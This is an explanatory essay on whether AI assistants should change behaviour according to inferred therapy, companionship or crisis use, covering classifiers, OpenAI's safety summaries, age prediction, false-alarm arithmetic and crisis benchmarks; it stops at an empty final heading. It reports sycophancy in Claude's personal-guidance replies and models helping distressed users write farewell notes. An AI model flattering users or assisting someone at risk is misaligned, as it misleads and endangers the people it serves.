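# Should general-purpose AI assistants change their behaviour according to the use they infer from a conversation?

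## One assistant, many uses: what the dispute is about

General-purpose AI assistants are chatbots designed for many kinds of task, the best known being ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People use them to write code and fix spreadsheets. Some of the same people also use them to talk about their depression, to cope with a lonely evening or, occasionally, to say that they want to die. Developers now build systems that infer how someone is using the assistant and change its behaviour to match, sometimes without telling the user. The dispute is over whether developers should do this, and under what conditions.

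Suppose a programmer types "I can't do this any more" two hours into a coding task, after the same test has failed for the ninth time. "This" almost certainly means the bug. A good reply would be brief, acknowledging that the problem is maddening, proposing a different approach and perhaps suggesting a break. A list of suicide hotlines would be absurd, and a programmer who got one would probably be more careful about what they typed afterwards.

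Someone else types the same sentence at one in the morning, to an assistant they have chatted with every night for three months because the flat is quiet. Now "this" could be the job, the insomnia, the loneliness or the chats themselves. A good reply keeps the warmth of the earlier conversations and asks what has become too much. If the answer is the chats, the assistant should not plead with the person to stay.

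After weeks of talk about depression, the assistant has to consider the serious reading first. Suicide-prevention training teaches people to ask directly whether someone is thinking of killing themselves, and the assistant should ask this plainly before offering any advice. If the answer is yes, it should find out how immediate the danger is, give the number of a crisis line, urge the person to contact someone who can be with them in person, and keep talking.

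The words are identical in all three cases, so the replies differ only because of context. Some inference is therefore unavoidable, and few people would object to an assistant that reads the conversation before answering. But context can mislead. A programmer may be depressed, and someone who has talked about depression for weeks may now be asking about a tax return. The disagreement is about systems that infer what the whole conversation is for (the inferred use) and let that conclusion determine which model answers, what it will discuss or who else is told.

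### Three uses and the norms behind them

Therapy-like use means working through emotional or psychological difficulties with the assistant, over one or more conversations. Companionship use means talking to it for company, friendship or romance. Crisis use means a conversation in which the user may be in immediate danger, for example because they are suicidal, acutely psychotic or manic. A crisis can arise during either of the other two uses, or during a coding session, because it is a state the user is in rather than something they want from the conversation.

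The boundaries between uses are not always clear. Anthropic, which develops Claude, studied millions of conversations for *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) and noticed that longer counselling or coaching chats occasionally turned into companionship, although the person had come for something else. The people who checked the automated sorting by hand also struggled to fit conversations into a single category.

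Each use has a human counterpart, and the counterparts play by different rules. Law and professional codes bind a therapist to confidentiality, with exceptions for serious danger, when the therapist may or must act to protect the client or somebody else. Therapists challenge their clients as part of the work, and they are available by appointment. A friend keeps secrets out of loyalty, challenges or lets things slide as the friendship allows, turns up when they can, and has no professional duty to act, though most friends would ring somebody if they were frightened. A crisis worker answers strangers at any hour and does little challenging, because the aim is to get the caller through the night. Crisis lines generally keep what they hear private up to the point of imminent danger, when many of them will send emergency services without the caller's consent. (Not all: Trans Lifeline, an American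 peer-support line, refuses to do so on principle.)

An assistant fits none of these roles well. It is available all night, like a crisis line, and for months on end, like a therapist, but it cannot visit anyone. Users bring expectations from whichever role suits them. One respondent in Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a national survey of Americans who use AI for social or emotional purposes, described AI as a place to vent suicidal feelings "without fear of judgment or action". Many crisis workers could not promise not to act. In the same survey, 31% said they had complete or a lot of trust that their AI conversations were private and confidential. An assistant that switches from a friend's norms to a crisis worker's would break the expectation that got these people talking, but never switching may leave someone alone with a suicide plan. Referring people to a professional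 does not always solve the problem. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that some people told Claude they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford one.

### Four policies

A developer has four broad ways of handling this. The nightly chat for company shows the differences best.

Under silent adaptation, the system changes the assistant's behaviour according to the use it infers and does not tell the user at the time. For example, a user might type "I can't do this any more" and get the next reply from a more cautious model, in a cooler tone, with no explanation. ChatGPT users who discovered this kind of switching in September 2025 objected loudly. The argument for silent adaptation is that a notice can itself do harm, because someone who learns that software has classed them as a suicide risk may feel humiliated and end the conversation.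 The argument against it is that users can't correct a wrong inference if they don't know the system has made one.

With announced adaptation, the assistant makes the same change but tells the person it has done so. The person can then reply that they only meant the night shifts. However, the announcement interrupts the conversation and makes every false alarm visible.

Under a policy of consistent behaviour and stated limits, the developer applies the same rules whatever people use the assistant for, and tells all users what it cannot or will not do, for example that it is not a therapist and cannot call anyone. The assistant still responds to what each person writes, so an explicit statement of suicidal intent gets the same treatment in a coding session as in the nightly chat. The policy is weakest for people who never state that intent outright and whose danger shows only in a pattern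 over weeks.

Under declared use, the user indicates what they are using the assistant for by picking a setting, opening a separate product or answering a question such as "Do you mean the code, or things in general?" The assistant accepts what they say. But the use can change during a conversation, and a person in crisis is unlikely to look for a menu. Users may also not recognise themselves in a setting's label. In the full tables for *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), 45% of the people whom the Elon survey classed as companion users called AI just a tool, like a search engine or calculator. Some of them use it only for amusement, but others may well confide in it and still never choose a setting marked "companion".

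A developer can combine these policies. The assistant might follow the same rules for everyone by default, offer a companion mode to adults who ask for one, and change its behaviour, telling the user it is doing so, when someone seems to be in immediate danger.

The stakes also depend on what the assistant changes. Tone is the mildest case, though users care about it more than one might expect. OpenAI's GPT-5 arrived in August 2025 with a flatter manner than its predecessor, and NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool?* (2025) recounts that the backlash forced the company to partly restore the older model within 24 hours. Changing what the assistant permits is a bigger step. If it refuses romantic roleplay or medication details to people it classes as vulnerable, anyone it misclassifies as vulnerable loses access to them too.

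Changing what the assistant presents as true is harder still to defend. To be kind, an assistant can reasonably choose which facts to give first, or how many to give at once, but the facts themselves stay the same. Yet an assistant can change what it presents as true without anyone designing it to. Anthropic found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in 9% of the conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. Often Claude had agreed outright that the other party was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account.

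The dispute also concerns who is told about a conversation, and whether the user is notified. An assistant's operator may pass a conversation to a human reviewer, a parent or the police, and an apology does not undo that. Few people would want a notice every time an assistant softened its tone, but an argument for changing tone without notice does not justify contacting the police without notice.

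### How common the uses are

The evidence comes from developers who count conversations and from pollsters who ask people.

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes an analysis of 1.5 million conversations by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard, done when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. The shares in the table below come from the United Nations University's summary of that study, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. For its 2025 study, Anthropic started with about 4.5 million Claude conversations and removed writing tasks, such as stories and blog posts, and roleplay in which the user had sent fewer than four messages. It ended with 131,484 conversations that it called affective, meaning personal exchanges that people enter out of emotional or psychological need. In 2026 Anthropic sampled another million conversations, filtered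 them for unique users, which left 639,000, and looked for people asking what they should do in their own lives.

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Elon's pollsters screened 4,031 American internet users in May. The newest survey figures come from Gallup and cover more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reported them in November in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*.

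| Source | Unit counted | Nearest to therapy-like use | Nearest to companionship use |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNU, on ChatGPT | messages | 1.9% (relationships and personal reflection) | 0.4% (games and role-play) |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude conversations | 2.9% (all affective use, companionship included) | under 0.5% (companionship and roleplay) |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Claude conversations, filtered for unique users | about 6% (personal guidance of any kind) | no figure |
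| Gottfried and colleagues | US adults, "ever" | 10% (emotional support or advice) | 4% |
| Elon University | US adult internet users, past six months | about 9% (discussing feelings) | about 5% (when lonely) |
| Gault, on Gallup | people aged 15 to 22 | 68% (advice of any kind) | 33% |

Most of the gap between the counts and the surveys arises because the counts measure conversations while the surveys measure people. If someone asks ChatGPT for a hundred things in a month and three are about a failing marriage, those are only 3% of that person's requests, but the person still answers "yes" in a survey. Pew's 10% of American adults is about 20% of chatbot users, since only about half of adults use chatbots. If those 20% spent one message in ten on emotional support, and all users sent the same number of messages, 2% of all messages would concern emotional support, which is about what the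 ChatGPT study found. Real use is surely less even, but both kinds of figure can be right.

Definitions account for much of the rest. Elon's headline figure, that 27% of adult internet users are "AI companion users", is far higher than those in the table because it counts anyone who had used AI for at least one of seven purposes. One of the seven was amusing or entertaining themselves, which 66% of the group had done. Only 32% of the group had discussed their feelings with AI, 20% had turned to it when lonely and 9% had used it for romantic chat. The table multiplies the first two of those shares by the 27%, which gives results close to Pew's. In Anthropic's studies, the later category includes careers, health and money, and relationships made up only 12% of it, so the increase from 2.9% to 6% does not show that emotional use doubled in a year.

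The labels also come from different sources, since a model sorts each chat into the developer's categories in a conversation count, whereas people choose the label themselves in a survey. A teenager who thinks of a chatbot as a companion may spend most evenings talking to it about homework and football, and a classifier will file those chats under those topics rather than companionship.

Age also matters. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that one in five American adults under 30 gets emotional support from chatbots. Gallup's respondents were even younger, while Claude is open only to adults. Gallup also found more loneliness among young people who used AI as a friend, but its researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness led to chatbot use, chatbot use led to loneliness, or something else caused both.

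Much of the companionship use behind the higher survey figures probably takes place on general-purpose assistants rather than products built for companionship. Pew found that 44% of American adults use ChatGPT and 3% use Character.ai, a service known for companion characters. In Elon's group of companion users, 83% had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and 8% had used Character.ai.

Which figure to use depends on the question. Anyone building a classifier needs the share of conversations, because it shows how rare the target is (crisis conversations are rarer still, well under 1% by OpenAI's estimate). Anyone asking how many people an unannounced change in behaviour could affect needs the surveys. On Pew's numbers, that is about one American adult in ten for emotional support alone. Even a small share can be a large number of messages, since 1.9% of 2.5 billion messages a day is more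 than 47 million. None of these figures shows how often people move from one use to another. Anthropic did not follow individual users across conversations in 2025, so its data cannot show how many people who first came for help with a CV were returning for companionship some months later.

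## How an assistant infers what a conversation is for

An assistant has to infer what someone wants before it replies, usually within seconds and often from very little text, whereas researchers can sort conversations weeks after they took place.

Suppose a user types "How do I make sure my sister gets all my passwords?" Most people who ask this are just being organised, for example because they have had a baby, or because a parent has died and left the family locked out of the parent's accounts. But someone preparing for suicide might ask it too, since putting one's affairs in order is a recognised warning sign, and an assistant can't tell from the question alone which kind of user is asking.

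### The assistant's own reading and the separate classifier

The model behind the assistant reads the question and the rest of its context, including the developer's standing instructions and the conversation so far, and writes a reply. It doesn't have to label the conversation as estate planning or as a crisis first. The interpretation shows only in the reply, which might be a comparison of password managers or a gentle question about why this has come up now. Developers influence the interpretation through instructions and training. Anthropic puts guidance on sensitive conversations in Claude's system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation starts. It also trains Claude with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for replies that people preferred or that fit the company's own idea of Claude's character.

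A classifier runs alongside the assistant and reads the same text, but it outputs a category or a probability, and the developer decides what score is high enough to act on. Other software can use that output, so a classifier can trigger actions that the assistant cannot take by writing a reply. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* describes safety routing, in which a real-time router sends the parts of a conversation that show acute distress to a different model. Adult users can also name a trusted contact. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, when automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that looks serious, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify this person, and a small trained team then reviews the situation.

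OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists among the tools that flag accounts and conversations for threats to other people. Trained staff then read the flagged material in context because, OpenAI acknowledges, automated systems can detect a signal but miss some of the intent or nuance. The reviewers can dismiss the flag or ban the user, and OpenAI tells the police if the danger to others seems imminent and credible.

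A flag may pass through several stages, and outsiders usually see only whether anything happened at the end. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes a test by Common Sense Media, an American group that advises families on technology. A tester posing as a 13-year-old, using an account linked to a parent's, spent 15 minutes talking to ChatGPT about harming herself, and the parent got no alert. The test does not show whether the classifier missed the danger or raised a flag that a later stage dismissed.

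### Anthropic's self-harm classifier

Anthropic runs a small model that scans active conversations on Claude.ai for moments when crisis resources might help. When it finds one, a banner offers the user a helpline, a chat with a trained person or services in their own country. The listings come from ThroughLine, which maintains a directory of crisis services in more than 170 countries. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* tells users that the banner comes from "a separate detection system, not from Claude directly". If users dismiss the banner, it will not appear again for about two hours.

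Under Anthropic's protocol for suicide and self-harm, the classifier detects suicidal users, people who want to help someone else in distress, and fiction with significant themes of suicide or self-harm. A novelist drafting a character's last letter may see a banner with a helpline number while Claude, correctly, goes on discussing the character. The classifier is partly detecting a subject, but a user who suddenly sees the banner could easily take it as a judgement about them.

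Anthropic accepts these unnecessary banners on the grounds that it would rather offer support to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does. That is reasonable for a banner, which takes a second to close, but not for calling the police. A classifier's sensitivity should depend on what it triggers, so a developer that connects an existing classifier to a more drastic action should reset its threshold.

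### One message, one conversation, several conversations

A system that judges each message separately is fast and does not need to store anything. It can catch "I'm going to kill myself tonight", but the question about passwords gives it almost no evidence of why the user is asking, so it must either bother many new parents or miss the few people in danger.

The rest of the conversation can make the purpose of the question clear. If the user has spent the past hour saying that the family would be better off without them, the question is alarming, and if they have been comparing life insurance policies, it probably isn't. But a longer conversation also contains the assistant's own earlier replies, and a model tends to stay consistent with them. An assistant that has treated someone's despair as banter for an hour may well go on doing so. Anthropic tested this with real conversations about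 mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm, which older Claude models had sometimes handled badly. Newer models continued these conversations from the middle, reading the earlier replies as their own. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for its predecessor, Opus 4.1. A separate classifier has no earlier replies of its own to stay consistent with, which is one reason to run one alongside the assistant.

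Now suppose the user talked about despair on Sunday and asks about the passwords on Wednesday, in a new chat. The new chat contains nothing from the old one, so the system can connect them only if it carries information over.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes how ChatGPT carries context between conversations using safety summaries, which are short, factual notes on earlier context that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. ChatGPT uses them in later conversations only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI has trained it to respond by calming the situation, withholding harmful details or suggesting something safer. This combines the two routes to an inference, because one model selects what to record and the assistant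 then interprets the note in light of the current question.

The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, though OpenAI says it may try similar methods for biological and cyber risks. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when the system should create a summary, how much earlier context is relevant and how long the model should take it into account. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time and separates them from ChatGPT's ordinary memory, which personalises replies, so users cannot turn off this use of context with the memory settings. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* says safety features may still use limited earlier context when memory is off, and its *Memory in ChatGPT* adds that this can also happen in temporary chats.

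To measure the effect of the May changes, OpenAI wrote difficult test conversations that imitated high-risk situations and counted how often the model gave the intended safe response. It reported these improvements:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI does not say whether these are relative gains or percentage points, and it gives no starting figures. If the model had responded safely in 40% of cases before, a relative gain of 50% would raise that to 60%, while a gain of 50 points would raise it to 90%.

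The numbers do set a limit on how good the earlier system can have been. No model can respond safely more than 100% of the time, so a relative gain of 50% is possible only from a starting point of two-thirds or lower, and a gain of 50 points only from a half or lower. On either reading, ChatGPT had been failing at least a third of the long self-harm tests. (OpenAI chose hard cases, so this is no estimate of failures in ordinary use.)

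It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the summaries, because OpenAI changed its policies and the model's training at the same time and reported only the combined effect. The company does not explain why results for self-harm improved more within a single conversation, while results for harm to others improved more across several. Without the starting figures, the difference could mean that some tests had more room for improvement.

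OpenAI also graded the summaries themselves, in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality average doesn't show how the errors are spread. Most summaries might contain a trivial slip, or five in six might be perfect and one in six might get the lowest mark. Either pattern could produce almost the same average. The difference matters to a user whose summary is wrong, particularly as the assistant may rely on it days later, when the user is no longer thinking about the earlier chat.

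OpenAI found no meaningful difference in how users rated replies in ordinary conversations with and without the summaries. This suggests that the summaries don't reduce everyday quality, but it doesn't show how they affect someone the system has wrongly marked as a risk. The company has not said how many users have a summary, how long "a limited time" is, or whether people can learn that a summary about them exists, read it or correct it.

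OpenAI has since gone further. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the company announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT will answer more conservatively when recent chats show warning signs of violence.

### Labelling loneliness and dependence

Loneliness and dependence are harder to define than suicidal intent, so a developer that wants to detect companionship use has to decide what counts. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) describes one way to do this. OpenAI researchers built a set of 25 classifiers, called EmoClassifiersV1, to study how people use ChatGPT, so the labels did not change its replies.

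Each classifier is a written question that the researchers give to a language model along with some of the conversation. One question is whether the assistant has used a pet name such as "honey" or "sweetie". The possible answers are yes, no and unsure. The researchers based the questions on the academic literature and on earlier safety testing of GPT-4o, and have published them, so anyone can check what a label means.

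The classifiers work in two tiers. Five broad ones check the whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and possible dependence on the model. Twenty narrow ones check for specific signs: twelve in the user's messages, six in the assistant's and two in exchanges between them. A narrow classifier runs only if a related broad one gives a positive result. Otherwise, the system records a negative result for it. This saves a lot of computing because most conversations have little emotional content, but anything the broad classifiers miss is also missing from the narrow counts.

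In the basic design, one flagged message is enough to label the whole conversation. Phang and colleagues point out that this biases the results towards false positives in long conversations. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a conversation of n messages is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for ten messages and 63% for a hundred. People who talk to an assistant for company tend to have long conversations, so this rule would make them look more troubled than they are. The researchers calculated an adjustment for length, and in their main study of ChatGPT use they had the model judge each conversation as a whole.

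The researchers validated each classifier on only a small set of internal examples and analysed only conversations in English. The labels correlated with what users reported in surveys, which suggests that they capture something real on average. But the researchers regard the labels as descriptive statistics about patterns of use and do not claim high precision for individual conversations. The tool can show differences between types of conversation, such as affective signs appearing three to ten times more often in voice chats than in text for most classifiers. It would be a weak basis for deciding that one user has become dependent and needs a less warm assistant.

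### Age prediction

ChatGPT already changes its behaviour based on an inference about who is using it. In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals including how long the account has existed, when the person is usually active, how their use changes over time and what age they have given. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics they talk about. When the estimate is uncertain, the user gets the more protective version of ChatGPT.

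ChatGPT's prediction of a user's age can override a date of birth the user has already entered. The prediction can also change, so an adult may be moved to the teen version after months in the ordinary one. The teen version restricts graphic violence and sexual or romantic roleplay, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says it should not use romantic language or encourage emotional dependence. A wrong guess about age could therefore suddenly change the relationship for an adult who talks to ChatGPT for company.

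OpenAI notifies an adult it has misclassified by email and through a prompt in ChatGPT. The user can restore the adult version by proving their age to Persona, an outside verification company, which asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes these within seven days and tells OpenAI only what it needs to know about the person's age. OpenAI then stops running age prediction on the account. This is a real remedy, but adults must hand over sensitive data to correct a mistake they did not make. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* criticised OpenAI for calling the process fast and simple without plainly labelling it as biometrics or facial recognition.

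Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many adults need the remedy for being wrongly judged to be under 18. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, observes that OpenAI has promised regular safety reports but has not committed to publishing error rates for age prediction. Meanwhile, OpenAI plans to expand its use of age prediction by giving less practical information about weapons to users it believes are under 18, even if their chats show no sign of violent intent.

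A wrong inference about use would be harder to correct than one about age, because users can prove their age with a passport but have no document to prove they were joking. If a system wrongly concludes that a user is suicidal or dependent, the only evidence against it may be the user's denial, which someone in real danger might also give.

### Inputs that mislead

Fiction makes a conversation's purpose harder to infer. A writer may need a convincing suicidal narrator, and the text will contain the signs that a classifier is meant to detect. A system told to ignore fiction would miss people who use stories to talk about themselves indirectly, or to ask for information that the assistant would otherwise withhold. Anthropic treats fiction as an ambiguous case in its tests of Claude, which seems right.

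Quotation causes a similar mistake. If someone pastes in a friend's message saying "I can't do this any more" and asks how to reply, the worrying words come from the user's account but describe the friend. The assistant can usually tell this from the rest of the request. A classifier given only the pasted message can't, and neither can the assistant in a later conversation if it relies on a summary that records the words but not who wrote them.

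Users who make dark jokes are speaking for themselves but don't mean their words literally. "This spreadsheet makes me want to die" is almost always a complaint about the spreadsheet. Knowing the user helps, since someone who says this every week is probably fine when they say it again. But people also joke about suicide to see how others react before admitting to suicidal thoughts, so a system that learns to disregard a user's jokes may miss a sign that the user is at risk.

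In its tests, Anthropic classes requests about suicide-prevention research as benign, meaning the assistant should help, and some other research requests as ambiguous. A student nurse and a person planning an overdose might both ask about a drug's toxicity, and either could say it was for study. OpenAI has stopped trying to infer the purpose of requests for detailed information about past mass attacks. Bot Mutiny reports that the company's new limits on this information apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking, so they also restrict historians.

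A classifier that performs well in English needs separate testing in other languages, with examples from people who speak them. Idioms make direct translation risky. A German who says "Ich kann nicht mehr", literally "I can no more", may be in despair or may be too full to eat more. EmoClassifiersV1 skips everything that is not in English, and OpenAI's published results for safety summaries have no breakdown by language.

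The hardest input to interpret is a practical request from someone in distress, because it may contain no distressing words. There is nothing about death or sadness in the question about passwords. An assistant can explain how to share a password manager and ask what prompted the question; a new parent could answer that in a few seconds. Accurate context from earlier chats would help the assistant judge how seriously to ask. But if Sunday's note records that the user talked about suicide and omits that they were discussing a film, Wednesday's question will look like part of a plan.

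## How often the inference is right

How often a system misreads its users depends on how well it tells cases apart and how rare the cases are. When a system tries to detect suicidal messages, their rarity causes most of its errors.

The usual starting point is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates how often three kinds of trouble appear in ChatGPT.

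| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |

The rows overlap because one person can be both suicidal and strongly attached to ChatGPT. In the first row, the figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes suicidal thoughts and implicit signs. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% came to 1.2 million people, as the Australian Psychological Society noted in *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

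These estimates date from October 2025, and OpenAI warned that they might change materially as it refined its definitions and methods. They also depend on the detector. Suppose 0.05% of messages are suicidal, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags one in a thousand harmless messages. It will flag about 0.145% of all messages, nearly three times the true share, so a developer needs to know its detector's error rates to work out the true share.

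### Why most alarms can be false

Recall is the share of real cases that a classifier flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, which is what matters to someone who has been flagged.

OpenAI's estimate implies that about 500 in every million messages show suicidal thoughts or intent. A classifier with 90% recall and 99% specificity would find 450 of those 500. It would also flag 1% of the 999,500 other messages, which makes 9,995 false alarms. Only 450 of its 10,445 flags would be correct, a precision of about 4%.

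Precision would stay under 5% even if the classifier caught all 500 cases, so better recall would barely help, but better specificity helps a great deal. The next table shows the precision for each of OpenAI's message rates, still assuming 90% recall.

| Target | 99% specificity | 99.9% specificity | 99.99% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts or intent (0.05%) | 4% | 31% | 82% |
| Heightened attachment (0.03%) | 3% | 21% | 73% |
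| Psychosis or mania (0.01%) | 1% | 8% | 47% |

OpenAI concedes in a footnote that useful recall means tolerating some false positives. It compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

A specificity of 99.9% is probably realistic, because most messages are about ordinary topics such as recipes or spreadsheets, and no competent classifier would flag them. If 1% of messages are hard cases, such as dark jokes, fiction and pasted texts from friends, and the classifier wrongly flags a tenth of those and nothing else, its overall specificity is 99.9%. But all the false alarms then affect people who write fiction, make dark jokes or are worried about a friend, and some of them will be flagged repeatedly.

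A second check can remove many false alarms. If a reviewer with the same assumed error rates reads each flag, and makes mistakes independently of the classifier, precision rises from 4% to about 80%, while recall falls to 81%. In practice their mistakes will overlap, since a convincing suicide note from a novel may fool both. The workload would also be large. ChatGPT has handled 2.5 billion messages a day, and at that volume even 99.9% specificity would produce about 2.5 million false alarms daily. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content.

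Context changes the arithmetic more cheaply. In terms of odds,

odds after a flag = odds before it × recall ÷ (1 − specificity).

With 90% recall and 99% specificity, a flag multiplies the odds that a message is suicidal by 90. For an ordinary message, that raises the probability from 0.05% to about 4%. If 5% of messages were suicidal among people who have talked about depression for weeks (another invented figure), the same flag would raise the probability for one of their messages to about 83%. This is why "I can't do this any more" can justify a direct question to one person and a debugging suggestion to another. A wrong note from an earlier chat can also raise the starting odds, which makes every later flag look more convincing than it should.

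### When a doubtful flag is worth acting on

A flag that is probably false can still be worth acting on, if acting is cheap and missing a real case is terrible. Let p be the probability that the person is in danger, C_F the cost of acting when they are not, and C_M the cost of failing to act when they are. Acting does harm only if the alarm is false, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_F. Doing nothing does harm only if the alarm is real, so its expected cost is p × C_M. Acting is the better choice when

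(1 − p) × C_F < p × C_M,

which rearranges to

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

As an invented example, suppose that missing someone in danger does 100 units of harm and showing an unnecessary helpline banner does 1. The banner is then worth showing if the chance of danger is above 1/101, or about 1%, so a flag that is right 4% of the time is enough. Calling a relative by mistake is much worse. It could reveal to a parent something their adult child has kept from them for years, and the child may never confide in the assistant again. If that does 50 units of harm, the threshold rises to 50/150, or about 33%. The 4% flag is far below that, and even the 31% flag from the stricter classifier is slightly below it.

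In the formula, C_M should count only the harm that the action would have prevented. If a banner helps one endangered person in ten, C_M falls from 100 to an average of 10. The threshold then rises to 1/11, or 9%, so the 4% flag no longer justifies showing the banner. Anthropic argues for tolerating unnecessary banners because they are only a small burden, but showing banners is justified only if they also do some good.

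When an inference has a low probability of being right, it is often best to ask a question. A frustrated programmer who is asked "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" will be bemused for a few seconds. The answer usually raises or lowers the probability a lot, though some people in danger will say no.

Precision is also only an average over all flags, so to decide about a particular person, a developer needs a calibrated score. If a score is calibrated, the inference is correct for about 30% of the messages scored at 30%. A chatbot's own statement of confidence is a poor substitute. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) asked chatbots to judge how urgently people in psychiatric difficulty needed care and to rate their own confidence. The chatbots reported high confidence 95.6% of the time, including in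 all 23 cases where they underrated an emergency.

### How well models recognise a crisis

Chatbots do fairly well when someone tells them everything at once. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested them on 112 invented cases at four levels of urgency, from routine care to immediate assessment. The chatbots underrated the urgency of 5.5% of the emergencies (uncertainty range about 2% to 16%), but still advised an assessment within 24 to 48 hours in each of them. Of their 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent, and they overrated the urgency of more than half of the routine cases.

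The chatbots ranked the cases by urgency in much the same order and differed mainly in their thresholds between levels of urgency. Those that missed fewer emergencies tended to overreact more. When the researchers adjusted each chatbot's thresholds, accuracy improved and the chatbots missed no more emergencies than before, so some of the overreaction was avoidable. However, the test was easier than real use in one respect, because few people in crisis write messages like the ones it used. Each chatbot received a single message, typically of more than 500 words, that contained every relevant fact.

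Distress may also surface hours into a conversation. Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, inserted 400 statements, some of them suicidal, at different points in therapy transcripts and synthetic conversations. They asked 49 models and eight clinicians to identify the suicidal ones. The clinicians' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.86 both at the start and after 200 turns. The models' scores fell as the conversations went on, but eight of the nine proprietary models still scored higher than the clinicians at 200 turns.

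The decline depended on the content of the conversation, not on length alone, and adversarial material caused the largest drop. Restating the instructions brought the leading models almost back to their starting level on the therapy transcripts. This favours a separate classifier, which can receive its instructions again with every message.

Models do worse when a person's distress is implicit in a request for help with a task. *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (Axios, August 2026) reports that Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with people who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. Transluce used anonymised patterns from OpenAI's and Anthropic's real traffic to make the conversations more realistic. Leading models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide outright, but most were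 too willing to help with farewell notes, suicide-related fiction and similar tasks when the person's distress should have been apparent.

Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, attributed this to poor detection. That may be only part of the cause, because some models urged the person to seek support and supplied the farewell note in the same reply. Those models had evidently detected a risk, so a better classifier would not fix their response.

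*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) gives the widest comparison of current models. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, along with criteria for a good reply. The median of 25 models met 82.5% of the criteria that concern recognising the crisis. The best met 93.3% and the worst, Llama 4 Maverick, met 20.2%. Every simulated user is in distress, so the benchmark measures something like recall but not specificity, and a model that treated everyone as suicidal would lose nothing on recognition.

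A benchmark that includes harmless messages can still mislead if experts disagree about how to label them. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) defined six kinds of crisis: suicidal ideation, self-harm without intent to die, anxiety crisis, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, and risk-taking. They collected about 239,000 messages from 12 public mental-health datasets, and four experts and three small models each labelled a sample of 206. In the journal version (2026), the best model, GPT-4o mini, matched an expert's label 74% of the time on average, while the experts matched each other about 66% of the time.

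GPT-4o mini then labelled a larger test set and classified 18.6% of it as suicidal ideation. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues think this mix reflects real-world prevalence, but the share is more than 350 times OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT messages. The assumed classifier, with 90% recall and 99% specificity, would have a precision of about 95% on their test set but 4% on ChatGPT's traffic. A precision figure from a benchmark therefore doesn't apply to a live service unless it is corrected for the base rate.

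### Safeguards in deployed products

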